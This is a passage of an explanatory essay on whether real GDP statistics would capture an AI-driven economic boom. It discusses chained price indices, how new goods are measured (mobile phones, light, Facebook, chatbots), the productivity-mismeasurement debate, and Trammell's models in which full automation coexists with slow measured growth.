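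Wentworth uses this against the common argument that growth has been smooth through many changes of technology, so AI will probably arrive smoothly too. He says real GDP would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it using prices from after the jump. Some things would still be expensive, perhaps paintings by old masters, and their slow growth would dominate the figures.

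Wentworth knew that BEA had switched to chaining, but after trying it out, he judged that the lesson for long-run growth was much the same. He believed that most other countries still used fixed prices, but a reader pointed out that nearly all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted chaining.

The difference matters even in his own example, where the Fisher index is √(3 × 1.36), so output roughly doubles. Nor did the share of spending that went to actual computers shrink when their prices were falling fastest. Between 1982 and 1987, prices fell by 17 percent a year and output rose by 34 percent a year, so spending on computers grew by about 11 percent a year, faster than the economy as a whole.

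### Erdil's reply

Ege Erdil, who later worked at the research group Epoch AI, replied in the comments under Wentworth's essay that chained growth gives revolutionized goods the right weight. His argument treats the economy as a single consumer whose welfare depends on the quantities of the goods consumed. Over a short period,

change in welfare = m₁ × change in quantity of good 1 + m₂ × change in quantity of good 2 + …

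where m is the benefit of one more unit of a good. A consumer who spends sensibly gets the same benefit from the last dollar spent on each good. Call that benefit λ. One more unit of a good is then worth λ times its price, so

change in welfare = λ × (price₁ × change in quantity₁ + price₂ × change in quantity₂ + …)

Dividing both sides by λ times total spending gives

change in welfare / (λ × total spending) = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

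The right-hand side, where s stands for spending shares and g for growth rates, is the formula for real GDP growth. Chained growth of 2 percent therefore means that the consumer has gained as much as if they had 2 percent more to spend at unchanged prices. On this view, a good whose price has collapsed gets a small weight when another unit of it would benefit the consumer little.

Over decades the argument becomes weaker, because the value of an extra dollar changes as people get richer, and prices do not reveal by how much. Erdil therefore agrees that real GDP cannot answer a question like how much better life is now than in 1960 without further assumptions. If spending shares stay constant, however, the yearly gains add up to a consistent index. In the example with computers it is

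1,024^0.10 × 1.105^0.90 = 2.19

This means the consumer is as well off as if they had 2.19 times the original amount of every good, though not necessarily 2.19 times as happy. The chained figure of 2.27 is slightly higher because halving a price is a large change for one yearly step. Chaining over shorter periods would bring the chained figure closer to 2.19.

The index is exact if preferences are homothetic, meaning that at given prices people divide their budget among goods in the same proportions however rich they are. This condition is weaker than the constant spending shares Erdil thought necessary, because it allows shares to change when prices do. So the fall in chained growth from 8.6 to 1.7 percent can accurately reflect consumers gaining less from each further doubling of computers.

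He also questioned whether a collapse in production cost is a good sign of a revolution. Wine made in 2058 is impossible to produce today at any cost and will become cheap in 2058, but nobody would call that a transformation. The 1960 price of a smartphone has a related flaw, because a rich buyer might have paid a fortune for the first one, but the country could not have bought a hundred million at that price.

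Wentworth accepted the mathematics but said his point was different. He still thought that someone who saw only the GDP curve could not tell that an electronics revolution had taken place.

### How much of the argument survives

Whether the revolution would be visible in real GDP depends on the product's share of spending. Without improvement in computers, growth in the example would be 1 percent a year. If computers double in quantity and halve in price each year, growth is 1.7 percent when they take 1 percent of spending, 8.6 percent when they take 10 percent and 24.5 percent when they take 30 percent. An observer could easily mistake the rise to 1.7 percent for an ordinary fluctuation, but not the rise to 8.6 or 24.5 percent. Real GDP can even mainly track the revolutionized good if people buy so much more of it that its share of spending does not fall.

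The same condition limits an even stronger claim, made in the Gulf Times opinion article *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, that the more powerful a technology is, the faster it disappears from measured GDP. The article imagines a drug that gives everyone a century of perfect health and costs almost nothing to make in automated factories. Such a drug would count for very little in GDP once its price fell to the cost of production. But a powerful technology can also open up so many uses that people spend more on it as it gets cheaper, as they did with computers in the 1980s.

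Wentworth's claim about a sudden jump holds for fixed late-year prices but usually not for chaining, because BEA's formula weights prices before and after the jump equally. If all ten years of change in the example happened between one year and the next, the Fisher index would be √(103.4 × 1.227). Measured output would then rise 11-fold, far more than the true gain of 2.19-fold.

Chained GDP would jump even if demand for computers were weak. Suppose their price fell by 99.9 percent and people bought only ten times as many, so their share of spending fell from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. Measured growth would be 39 percent that year and close to 1 percent afterwards. Using only prices from after the fall, growth that year would be just 1.1 percent, consistent with the smooth curve that Wentworth describes.

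The size of the spike depends on the share of spending that went to computers beforehand. If computers had taken only 0.1 percent of spending before the same fall in price, measured growth would have been 1.4 percent. A sudden leap in a technology that few people were paying for could therefore barely show up in measured growth. A good that nobody could buy before the jump raises a further problem because it has no earlier price.

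Wentworth has a stronger case when he says that smooth growth in the past is poor evidence about how smoothly technology advances. GDP growth is an average over thousands of goods, so a leap in one with a small share of GDP barely changes it. Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, shows that steady growth in measured GDP does not require exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods. In his model, a constant number of new goods appears in each period, and real GDP can keep growing because of how their prices and quantities change after their introduction.

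Wentworth also sees an advantage in how real GDP works. He cites the writer Jason Crawford's view that nearly every major industry was advancing quickly a century or two ago, whereas recent progress has been mostly in information technology. If so, slower GDP growth correctly reflects how narrow that progress has been. By the same logic, GDP would register AI clearly if AI raised the output of almost everything. If all quantities grow by 30 percent, real GDP grows by 30 percent whatever the weights. The choice of prices matters most when AI transforms some industries and leaves others, such as housing, mostly unchanged.

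### Price falls that the official index missed

Chained GDP is only as accurate as the price indices it uses. In *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018) investigated why official US chip prices had almost stopped falling although chips were still improving quickly. They focused on microprocessors, which made up about half of US semiconductor shipments.

The official index tracked the price of each chip model, which works if the manufacturer cuts the price of an old chip when a better one comes out. But during the 2000s Intel, the dominant manufacturer, increasingly left its list prices unchanged over a chip's life. Suppose it sells a chip for $300, then releases one that is 50 percent faster for $300 and leaves the old chip's price unchanged. Buyers get much more for their money, but the index does not change because no individual chip has become cheaper.

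Byrne and colleagues instead built a hedonic index, which fell by 42 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell by 6 percent a year. The hedonic index implies that a dollar bought almost nine times as much chip performance at the end of those four years as at the start. The official index implies an increase of less than 1.3 times. Until 2004, however, the official index had fallen faster than the hedonic measures.

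These numbers overstate the effect on GDP, because most chips are intermediate goods that reach their final buyers inside other products. If the price index for computers is right, correcting the index for chips mainly shifts measured growth from computer makers to chipmakers and leaves the total much the same. But the computer index may also have missed the improvement, in which case measured total growth is too low. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* reports that the researchers were puzzled that official computer prices had also fallen slowly by historical standards, since computers depend on microprocessors for their performance. They suspected that the computer index might also have measurement problems.

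## Mobile phones and free software: how GDP treats new goods

Statisticians could at least measure the fall in computer prices, because computers were on sale before and after it, but mobile phone service had no price in the United States until it went on sale in 1983. Statistical offices usually handle such cases by comparing only goods that were on sale in both periods. *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the CPI* (Hausman 2002) describes how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics adds a new good to its basket at the current price and waits for that price to change. If the service later gets cheaper, the consumer price index (CPI) falls slightly and real GDP is slightly higher. Neither figure includes what people gained when the service first became available.

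Suppose a household starts spending $50 a month on a mobile phone and $50 less on restaurant meals. Its total spending is the same and no price in the index has changed, so its measured real consumption is the same too. The household presumably prefers the phone to the meals, since it chose to switch, but the accounts record no gain.

### The price at which nobody buys

In 1940, the economist John Hicks proposed a way to fill in the missing price of a new good. Before the launch, people bought none of it, as if it had been too expensive for everyone. Statisticians could therefore use the lowest price at which nobody would buy it, called the reservation price, as the missing price. They could then treat the good's arrival as a fall from the reservation price to the launch price.

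Imagine 100 people in order of what they would pay for a month of phone service. The keenest would pay just under $100, the next a dollar less, and so on down to nothing. On a graph with price up the side and the number of subscribers along the bottom, this demand curve is a straight line. It starts at $100 with no subscribers and slopes down to 100 subscribers at a price of zero. If the launch price is $50, then 50 people subscribe and pay $2,500 between them. The keenest would have paid almost $50 more than that price and the last hardly any more, so the average subscriber gains $25. The total gain is the triangle between the line and the launch price:

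missed surplus = ½ × (reservation price − launch price) × quantity = ½ × ($100 − $50) × 50 = $1,250

Nobody observes sales near the reservation price, but Hausman gives a shortcut that needs only total spending and the price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. For a straight line,

missed surplus = spending / (2 × elasticity)

In the example, raising the price by 1 percent (50 cents) reduces the number of subscribers by 1 percent, so the elasticity is 1 and the surplus is again $1,250. Dividing the missed surplus by GDP gives roughly the growth that the statistics leave out when the good arrives.

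A straight line is a cautious assumption, because demand curves probably get steeper at high prices, where a few people want the good very badly. If the elasticity is instead the same at every price, the missed surplus is spending / (elasticity − 1). With an elasticity of 2, this is four times the straight-line figure, so the same sales data can produce very different estimates of a new good's value.

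### Fifteen years without mobile phones

Hausman (1999), in *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI*, applied this theory to American mobile phones. According to NBER's *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward* (1997), he collected prices since 1985 from companies in the 30 largest metropolitan areas, home to about 41 percent of the population. Subscribers were paying an average of $48.84 a month, or about $24 billion a year altogether. Hausman conservatively estimated that consumers also gained about $24 billion from the service in 1996. In the straight-line formula, a gain equal to spending implies an elasticity of 0.5 and a reservation price of about $147 a month, three times the average bill.

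The official index showed telecommunications prices rising by 1.02 percent a year between 1988 and 1996. Hausman's corrected index fell by 1.28 percent a year, so the official index overstated annual price growth by about 2.3 percentage points. The estimate is sensitive to method. *New Products and Price Indices*, Hausman's later summary of his research, put the bias for 1988 to 1997 at between 0.8 and 1.9 points.

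The Bureau of Labor Statistics added mobile service to the CPI in February 1998, when more than 55 million Americans were using it. The index did not move, because the price was the same as the month before. Hausman calculated that the CPI had missed about half of the fall in price because of the 15-year delay, and that adding the service in 1988 would have reduced the missed share to a quarter. Adding it on the first day would have captured every later price cut but none of the gain from the service's arrival.

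For GDP as a whole, the error was small. If telecommunications made up 2 percent of all spending, a bias of 2.3 points would lower measured growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

### Light since 1800

Small errors can accumulate over a long period if each new product replaces the last. The economist William Nordhaus studied this for artificial light by estimating how long people had to work to obtain 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a 70-watt incandescent bulb gives off in an hour. Measuring in hours of work avoids the need for a price index. His series, which appears in Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019), runs from 100,000 BCE to 1992. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* puts the figure at 5.4 hours in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992. An hour's work bought 45,000 times as much light in 1992 as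 in 1800.

A price index can miss much of this because people buy lamps and fuel, not lumens. An incandescent bulb in 1990 gave about 14 lumens per watt, and a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992 gave about 68. A household that switched bulbs could get the same light with about a fifth of the electricity. But if statisticians track the prices of bulbs and electricity separately, and treat the fluorescent bulb as a new product, they find no fall in the price of light, and the household's smaller electricity purchases look like lower consumption.

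Light also shows why even a huge correction to one price may not change GDP growth much. *Seven centuries of energy services* reports that by 2000 light in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 price, and that each person used 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore rose at most slightly more than twofold, while GDP per person rose 15-fold. Light's share of income fell to about a seventh of its 1800 level, so an error in its price had proportionally less effect on measured GDP growth.

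### Asking people what they would accept

Free services are harder to value than phones or lamps because there is no spending from which to estimate a demand curve. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) asked people how much money they would accept to give up such services. The B stands for benefits, and they published the measure in a journal in 2025.

In their main experiment, run in 2016 and 2017, they offered 2,885 American Facebook users a choice between keeping the service and giving it up for a month in return for money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from 12 amounts between $1 and $1,000. To make people answer truthfully, the researchers carried out the choice of one participant in 200, and checked for 30 days that those who had sold their access stayed off Facebook. The median user wanted $42.17 to give up Facebook for the month, with a 95 percent confidence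 interval of $33 to $54. More than a fifth of those offered $1,000 refused it.

The median is $506 a year, or $102 billion for 202 million American users. Adding that to GDP in 2017, and nothing in 2003 because Facebook did not yet exist, raises growth over the 14 years from 28.8 to 29.5 percent, an increase of about 0.05 percentage points a year. A second method, which uses an estimated reservation price of $2,152 a year, gives 0.11 points.

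The second method's result depends heavily on that reservation price. The researchers got $2,152 by extending a straight line through the answers, leaving out the $1 and $1,000 offers. Including those two offers raised the reservation price to $8,126 and annual growth to 2.20 percent, compared with the official 1.83 percent. A rule of thumb that sets the reservation price at twice what the median user would accept gave $780 and growth of 1.84 percent. The adjustment could therefore be trivial or quite large, depending on the part of the demand curve with the least reliable data.

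Another problem is specific to social networks, because each participant was pricing a month away from Facebook while friends stayed on it. Some of the $42 may be compensation for being left out, which no one would need if everyone left together, so multiplying $42 by the number of users could overstate what the service adds.

A standard objection is that GDP measures production, not welfare, so it should leave these benefits out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree with the premise and conclude that a separate measure is needed. They also reject the idea that GDP already covers free services through advertising, because advertisers pay for the number of people who see a page, regardless of how much those people value it.

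The total could be large if statisticians counted all such services. Riley cites preliminary research that valued the leisure British households produce with digital services at 8 percent of GDP. But counting this leisure would change GDP growth only to the extent that its value rose.

### Generative AI at $11 or $124 a month

Several of the same researchers have since applied the method to chatbots. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for an amount between $1 and $500. They surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

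| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean payment wanted for one month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median payment wanted for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total surplus, using the mean | $116 billion a year | $172 billion a year |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the value of generative AI to consumers at $183 billion in July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. Suppliers earned far less from consumers, an estimated $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025.

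These totals depend heavily on a minority of users. Using the median, as in the Facebook study, would have given a figure of about $16 billion for March 2026. The mean is the right basis for a total, but it is sensitive to how people answer the highest offers. Twelve percent refused $500, and the calculation counts them as wanting no more than that, which could make the total too low. But the choices were hypothetical and nobody lost access to a chatbot, so people had less reason to think hard about what they would accept.

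At face value, the surplus grew by $67 billion in a year. US GDP is more than $30 trillion, so including the surplus would have added about 0.2 percentage points to growth. That is more than either estimate for Facebook, but far below the growth of 20 or 30 percent a year that forecasters associate with transformative AI.

### A legal memo for $20

So far the new good has mostly added to what people already had. AI may also replace services that households pay a lot for, as it did for the family that used a free chatbot instead of a travel agent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that when phones began to include cameras at no extra charge, a consumer who stopped buying cameras gained exactly as much as measured GDP lost.

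Suppose a household spends $100,000 in one year, including $8,000 for a lawyer's memo on a disputed inheritance. The next year it needs another memo and gets one from an AI service for $20. All other prices stay the same, and at first the household banks the $7,980 it saved.

If statisticians treat the two memos as the same service, they record one memo in each year and a 99.75 percent fall in price. The household consumes what it did before, so its real consumption is unchanged even though its spending has dropped to $92,020. If they treat the memos as different products, neither has a price in both years, so the price index covers only the other goods. Those prices have not changed, so the whole drop in spending counts as an 8 percent fall in real consumption.

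Now let the household spend the $7,980 on furniture and holidays. If the memos are the same service, it has the same legal advice as before and more of everything else:

index at old prices = $107,980 / $100,000 = 1.080

index at new prices = $100,000 / $92,020 = 1.087

Fisher index = √(1.080 × 1.087) = 1.083

If they are different products, spending is back at $100,000, the price index has not changed, and the household seems to have gained nothing.

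| Change in real consumption | Savings left in the bank | Savings spent on other goods |
|---|---|---|
| Memos treated as one service | 0% | +8.3% |
| Memos treated as different products | −8.0% | 0% |

Whatever the household does with the money, treating the memos as different products lowers measured growth by about 8 percentage points, roughly the share of the budget that went to the lawyer. The higher figures are right only if the AI memo is as good as the lawyer's. If it omits a deadline that a lawyer would have caught, the true change is between the lower and higher figures. The whole country gains as the household does only if someone produces the extra furniture and holidays, perhaps people who used to work at the law firm.

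Many buyers of $20 memos would never have hired a lawyer. If a household would have paid at most $300 for the advice, GDP misses $280 of surplus. Valuing the memo at the $8,000 a lawyer charges would greatly exaggerate the gain. Estimating AI's output by multiplying the number of tasks it does by the wages of the people who used to do them risks the same mistake.

### The productivity debate of the 2010s

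Economists have already argued over whether errors like these could hide a technological boom. US output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2015, while smartphones and social networks were spreading. Some suspected that productivity was still growing fast and that the statistics understated it.

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how large the measurement error would have to be to explain the slowdown. Without the slowdown, output in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. The unmeasured benefits of technology would have to have grown by that much since 2004. A total benefit of $8,400 per person in 2015 would not be enough, because people also got unmeasured benefits in 2004.

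Estimates of the value of the internet fell well short of the missing output. Most were no more than a tenth of it, and the largest, which put a generous price on the time people spent online, approached $1 trillion, according to the American Economic Association. In the Facebook results, the service was worth 0.05 to 0.11 points a year, so it would take between 14 and 30 services as valuable to account for a slowdown of 1.5 points.

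Syverson also found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no bigger where digital technology made up more of the economy. If mismeasurement were the whole explanation, output per worker in the American industries that make and service that technology would have had to rise by 363 percent in 11 years. He also considered whether companies were paying people to make products they then gave away. That would make national income exceed national product, which it did, but the gap opened in 1998, before the slowdown, and came from profits rather than wages.

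Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem*, corrected the official figures for computer hardware and found that the productivity slowdown became larger. Statisticians had understated improvements in hardware for years, but the error had more effect on measured American productivity before 2004, when more of the equipment was made in the United States. The correction therefore raised productivity growth more before the slowdown than during it.

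These findings imply that the missed benefits did not grow enough to explain the slowdown, though the benefits may still be large. Similarly, if statistics miss half a point of growth every year, an AI-driven jump in growth from 2 to 20 percent will still be obvious. The jump would be hidden only if the error became very large.

### How AI could differ from smartphones

The legal memo suggests how that might happen. Facebook replaced little of what people were already buying, but AI could replace lawyers, tutors, accountants and therapists. Whenever statisticians treat an AI service and the human service it replaces as different products, measured growth is too low by roughly the share of spending that moves from the human service to the AI. If 10 percent of household spending moved this way over ten years, measured consumption growth would be about one percentage point a year too low, an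 error two-thirds the size of the slowdown Syverson studied.

Growth of 20 percent in a single year could stay hidden in this way only if the services that AI replaced at almost no cost made up about 18 percent of spending and statisticians missed the connection every time. That seems unlikely to continue for long, since they would see whole industries disappearing. This limit doesn't apply to new goods that replace nothing, such as the hypothetical cheap drug in the Gulf Times article that gives people a century of health.

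Statisticians may also find AI services harder to match with earlier products than phones or light bulbs were. Coyle and Poquiz ask what unit would measure the output of songs written by AI. It could be the number of songs or their length, and it is not obvious whether such a song should have the same value as one by Taylor Swift. Without an agreed unit, statisticians cannot measure how far the price has fallen. AI features are also added to search engines and office software that people already use, without a separate price.

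AI could therefore cause a bigger error in GDP than smartphones did, though none of this is evidence that it has. New goods can also slow growth even when statisticians measure them perfectly, so a disappointing GDP figure would not prove that GDP was missing AI's benefits. Surveys of chatbot users are still the best direct evidence, and they do not show the value users place on AI rising in step with its capability. Between March and July 2026 the number of users grew, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the average payment they wanted for giving up AI fell slightly.

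## Model economies in which everything is automated and GDP growth stays slow

If surveys revealed exactly what people would pay for each new product, statisticians could add the missing consumer surplus to real GDP and correct the errors that Hausman and Brynjolfsson studied. The economist Philip Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that even this corrected figure could grow more slowly in the better of two futures.

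He accepts that GDP goes with prosperity when people compare rich and poor countries, booms and slumps, or one century and the next, but he doubts that it does when they compare possible futures. He thinks people today comparing two possible futures up to 2046 should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

### When real GDP is well behaved

Growth in real GDP matches growth in welfare if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic. A person with $20,000 to spend and a person with $200,000 would then both spend, say, 10 percent of it on food and 3 percent on concerts. Economists can describe such preferences with a utility function U, a number that is higher for collections of goods that people prefer. For homothetic preferences, they can choose U so that it scales with the collection:

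U(k times as much of every good) = k × U

Having twice as much of everything doubles U, though it need not make anyone twice as happy.

As Erdil showed, real GDP growth over a short period equals the change in welfare divided by λ × total spending, where λ is the benefit from the last dollar spent. If U scales with quantities, λ × total spending equals U itself, by a theorem of the mathematician Leonhard Euler, so

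growth of real GDP = change in U / U = growth of U

With homothetic preferences, the link holds over any period. U depends only on what people consume now, so the order in which goods became abundant makes no difference.

Real people do not have such preferences. Trammell points out that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does.

### Two routes to the same economy

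Without common, homothetic preferences, real GDP depends on the route an economy took as well as where it ended up. Suppose everyone's utility is

U = log(x₁) + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of two goods and log is the natural logarithm. One more unit of good 2 always adds 1 to utility. One more unit of good 1 adds 1/x₁, so it is worth less and less as good 1 becomes abundant. If a unit of good 2 costs $1, a unit of good 1 therefore costs $1/x₁, and total spending on good 1 is always $1. Its share of spending is 1/(1 + x₂).

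Suppose the economy starts with one unit of each good and ends with four units of good 1 and nine of good 2. As good 2 grows, total spending rises from $2 to $10 while both prices stay the same, so real GDP rises fivefold. Good 1's contribution depends on whether it grows before or after good 2. If it grows first, it accounts for half of all spending and raises GDP by a factor of 4^(1/2), which is 2. If it grows second, it accounts for only a tenth of spending and raises GDP by a factor of 4^(1/10), which is about 1.15.

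| Order of events | Contribution of good 1 | Contribution of good 2 | Rise in real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 grows first | 2.00 | 5 | 10-fold |
| Good 2 grows first | 1.15 | 5 | 5.7-fold |

People end up with exactly the same goods in both cases, and the statisticians have chained their figures without any error.

Differences between people can have the same effect. In an interview with Epoch AI, where he is now a researcher, Trammell imagines two groups who like different things and take turns being rich. GDP grows more if the output of each group's favorite goods grows while that group is rich, because those goods then make up a large share of spending. He also imagines a second United States, identical to the real one in 1950 and 2025, in which the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Depending on what else happened in between, its perfectly measured real GDP growth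 over the 75 years could be any number.

Trammell concludes that real GDP is not a quantity. His interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that physicists use amounts that depend on the path, such as the work done in moving an object. Ho is right that a path-dependent number can still be meaningful. But because real GDP growth depends on the path the economy takes, a forecast of tenfold growth does not determine how much people will have at the end of it.

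Economists who study price indices have known this since at least the 1970s. Trammell thinks most others have forgotten it.

### Food and string quartets

His simplest model begins with an economy that produces only food, and 5 percent more of it each year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once there are a fair number of performances, their quantity grows by 1 percent a year. Nobody can get unlimited satisfaction in a day from apples or from the same piece of music, so the utility from each good approaches a ceiling ū:

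utility from a good = ū + (x + c)^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ), with θ greater than 1

Here θ sets how quickly the utility of an extra unit falls as people consume more of a good, and the constant c makes the utility of having none of the good zero. Total utility is the sum of the utilities from the two goods.

Take θ = 2. When people have plenty of a good, one more unit of it adds about 1/x² to utility. The price is proportional to that, so spending on the good, which is price times quantity, is proportional to 1/x. Food grows four percentage points a year faster than quartets, so spending on food falls by about 4 percent a year relative to spending on quartets. Starting from the year in which the two are equal, growth then develops as follows:

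| Years later | Food's share of spending | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 1.1% |

Real GDP rises about fivefold over that century. If nobody had invented the quartet, it would have risen 148-fold, even though people would have had the same amount of food and no music.

If the quartets then disappear, measured GDP falls further, because the good that accounts for most of the spending is shrinking to nothing. The economy again produces only food, and exactly as much as if there had never been any music, but its real GDP is permanently lower.

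Counting the missing surplus would raise GDP in the period when quartets arrived, but it would not fix the problem, because quartets would still grow by 1 percent a year and have nearly all of the weight. Saying that GDP measures production and was never meant to measure welfare does not help either. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, note that the world without quartets eventually has arbitrarily higher GDP without being a better place.

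The example works because output of the new good grows more slowly than output of the old one. Many new goods grow faster than older ones: output of computer chips, for instance, has grown far faster than that of musical performances. Trammell offers two reasons why a future with more inventions could still have slower growth. First, researchers must divide their time among more products, so each may improve more slowly. Second, where firms learn by producing, they may take longer to increase output of an expensive new product than of one they already make in large numbers.

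In an extreme version of the research argument, scientists who work on a single good raise its output by 5 percent a year, and scientists who divide their time among n goods raise the output of each by 5/n percent. With ten goods, growth is half a percent a year. People prefer to have all ten, so of the possible futures, they are best off in the one with the slowest GDP growth. Within each future, however, countries with higher GDP would still be more prosperous than those with lower GDP, and later centuries would be more prosperous than earlier ones. The familiar evidence that GDP tracks prosperity would look the same as it does now, so it cannot rule out Trammell's argument.

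### From 2 percent to 30 percent to 1.5 percent

Trammell (2025) applied the idea to AI in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. In the model, everyone has the utility function log(x₁) + x₂ from the two-routes example. At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows by 2 percent a year, so GDP does too.

When people have one unit each of good 1, an advance in technology automates all production and makes good 2 possible. The two goods are equally easy to make, so they have the same price. At this point, a little more of either good adds utility at a rate of 1 per unit. That rate falls as people consume more of good 1 but stays constant for good 2. People therefore keep consuming one unit of good 1 and use all additional capacity to make good 2.

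For 14 years, productivity in both industries grows by 30 percent a year. Compounded continuously, this raises the capacity of the economy to

e^(0.30 × 14) = 66.7

People use one unit of that capacity for good 1 and about 66 for good 2. Since the prices are equal, GDP has grown by 30 percent a year, and good 1's share is 1/(1 + 66), or 1/67.

After that, productivity in good 1 starts growing by 100 percent a year while productivity in good 2 stops growing. Each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, its price halves and so does the benefit of another unit. People have no reason to move any spending from one good to the other. The share of good 1 stays at 1/67, good 2 stays at 66 units, and

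growth of real GDP = (1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) = 1.5%

| Period | GDP growth if good 2 exists | GDP growth if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2% | 2% |
| Next 14 years | 30% | 30% |
| From then on | 1.5% | 100% |

Ten years into the last period, output of good 1 is about 22,000 times its level at the start of the period, while real GDP has risen by 16 percent. Utility is about 76 at that point. Without good 2, utility would be 14, although GDP would grow almost 70 times faster.

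GDP misses no consumer surplus when good 2 arrives in this model, because its price is then exactly the reservation price, the most people would pay for the first unit.

GDP growth in Trammell's example need not stay at 1.5 percent. If the growth of good 1 keeps accelerating, GDP growth rises too, but only 1/67 as much. But if the utility from good 1 has a ceiling, its share of spending can shrink so fast that GDP growth falls to zero even as output of good 1 grows explosively. More realistically, good 2 would later start growing fast too, but by then a third good would have arrived and would be growing slowly.

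### An endless line of goods

Trammell models that longer story and compares it with books. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are free in any quantity, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

The model has a continuous range of goods, numbered from zero upward. At time t, every good with a number up to t is free and unlimited. A good with a higher number n has a price of i = n − t, its distance from the free goods. This price falls by one each year, so every good eventually becomes free. Consuming x units of any good gives utility of 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1, and each person has a budget of 1/4.

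One more unit of a good adds e^(−x) to utility and costs i. Consumers get the most from their budget when the gain per dollar, λ, is the same for every good they buy:

e^(−x) / i = λ, so x = −log(λi)

To find λ, add up price times quantity over all the goods people buy and set the total equal to the budget. If λ = 1, the quantity is −log i, which is positive only for goods at a distance of less than 1. Total spending is then

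∫₀¹ −i log i di = 1/4

This is exactly the budget, so λ is indeed 1. Dividing spending on each good by 1/4 gives its share:

share = −4i log i

As a year passes, i falls by one. The quantity −log i therefore rises at a rate of 1/i, and dividing by the quantity gives the growth rate:

growth = 1 / (−i log i)

Multiplying the two gives 4, whatever the value of i. Adding up over all distances from 0 to 1,

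growth of real GDP = ∫₀¹ 4 di = 4 = 400% a year

| Distance from being free | Quantity bought | Share of spending per unit of distance | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171% |

Output of each good grows quickly at first, because people start out buying almost none of it, then more slowly, and then ever faster until the good becomes free. By then its share of spending is close to zero, because people have moved on to goods later in the sequence. GDP growth therefore stays constant even though output of every good reaches infinity within a finite time.

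Trammell tentatively guesses that something similar helps explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady since populations stopped growing quickly. He cites evidence from James Bessen that as important kinds of goods became more abundant, their share of spending first rose and then fell. In Horii's model, a steady flow of new goods also produces steady GDP growth.

The 400 percent growth rate in this model depends on how quickly goods become free. If AI made technology advance ten times faster, so that i fell by ten a year, GDP growth would be 4,000 percent. GDP in this economy doesn't show the explosive growth of each good, but it would clearly show a general acceleration in the arrival and development of goods. Growth stays low only if AI changes which goods people get, or how quickly some improve relative to others, as it does in the model with 1.5 percent growth.

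### Baumol's cost disease and Riedel's objection

Industries with slow productivity growth can hold back growth in the whole economy, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed that it takes as many musicians to play a string quartet as it did two centuries ago. Industries like this become expensive compared with manufacturing. If people keep buying from them, these industries take a growing share of spending, and overall growth slows toward theirs.

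A related argument, now a common reason to doubt that AI will cause explosive growth, is that some tasks hold up the rest of production. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these tasks weak links. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, and he argues that growth will not take off until machines do the vast majority of such tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. They argue that the tasks people still do hold back explosive growth despite this.

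Trammell's models are meant to show that GDP growth could stay slow even if machines could do everything. Supporters of explosive growth can argue that such machines would leave no tasks that only humans can do, but the good that slows growth could be one that machines make without humans. It only has to be new, in high demand, and slow for machines to make more of.

In the comments on the 2025 post, Jess Riedel objected that automation had little to do with the result. Riedel rewrote the model so that both goods had always been available, with productivity growing at a high rate r₁ for good 1 and a low rate r₂ for good 2. With the same utility function, people buy only good 1 until they have one unit of it, and then start buying good 2. From that time,

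share of good 1 = e^(−r₂t)

growth of real GDP = r₂ + (r₁ − r₂) × e^(−r₂t)

GDP growth starts at r₁ and falls toward r₂ without any new invention or automation. A sudden increase in both productivity growth rates would not prevent the decline. Riedel concluded that the result came from the shape of the utility function. People's tastes may contain such turning points, but there is no particular reason to expect one when AI arrives. The effects of past productivity gains should therefore be a reasonable guide to AI's effects.

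Trammell was happy to call the effect "basically Baumol" if good 2 had been available all along but was too expensive. But he did not think it had to be a coincidence for the new good and faster productivity growth to arrive together, because a technology that can automate everything could bring both. It will probably also let people make things they would never otherwise have made. The turning point also does not have to be near today's standard of living. At 30 percent growth, the economy would soon be hundreds of times larger, and people's tastes could change at any point along the way.

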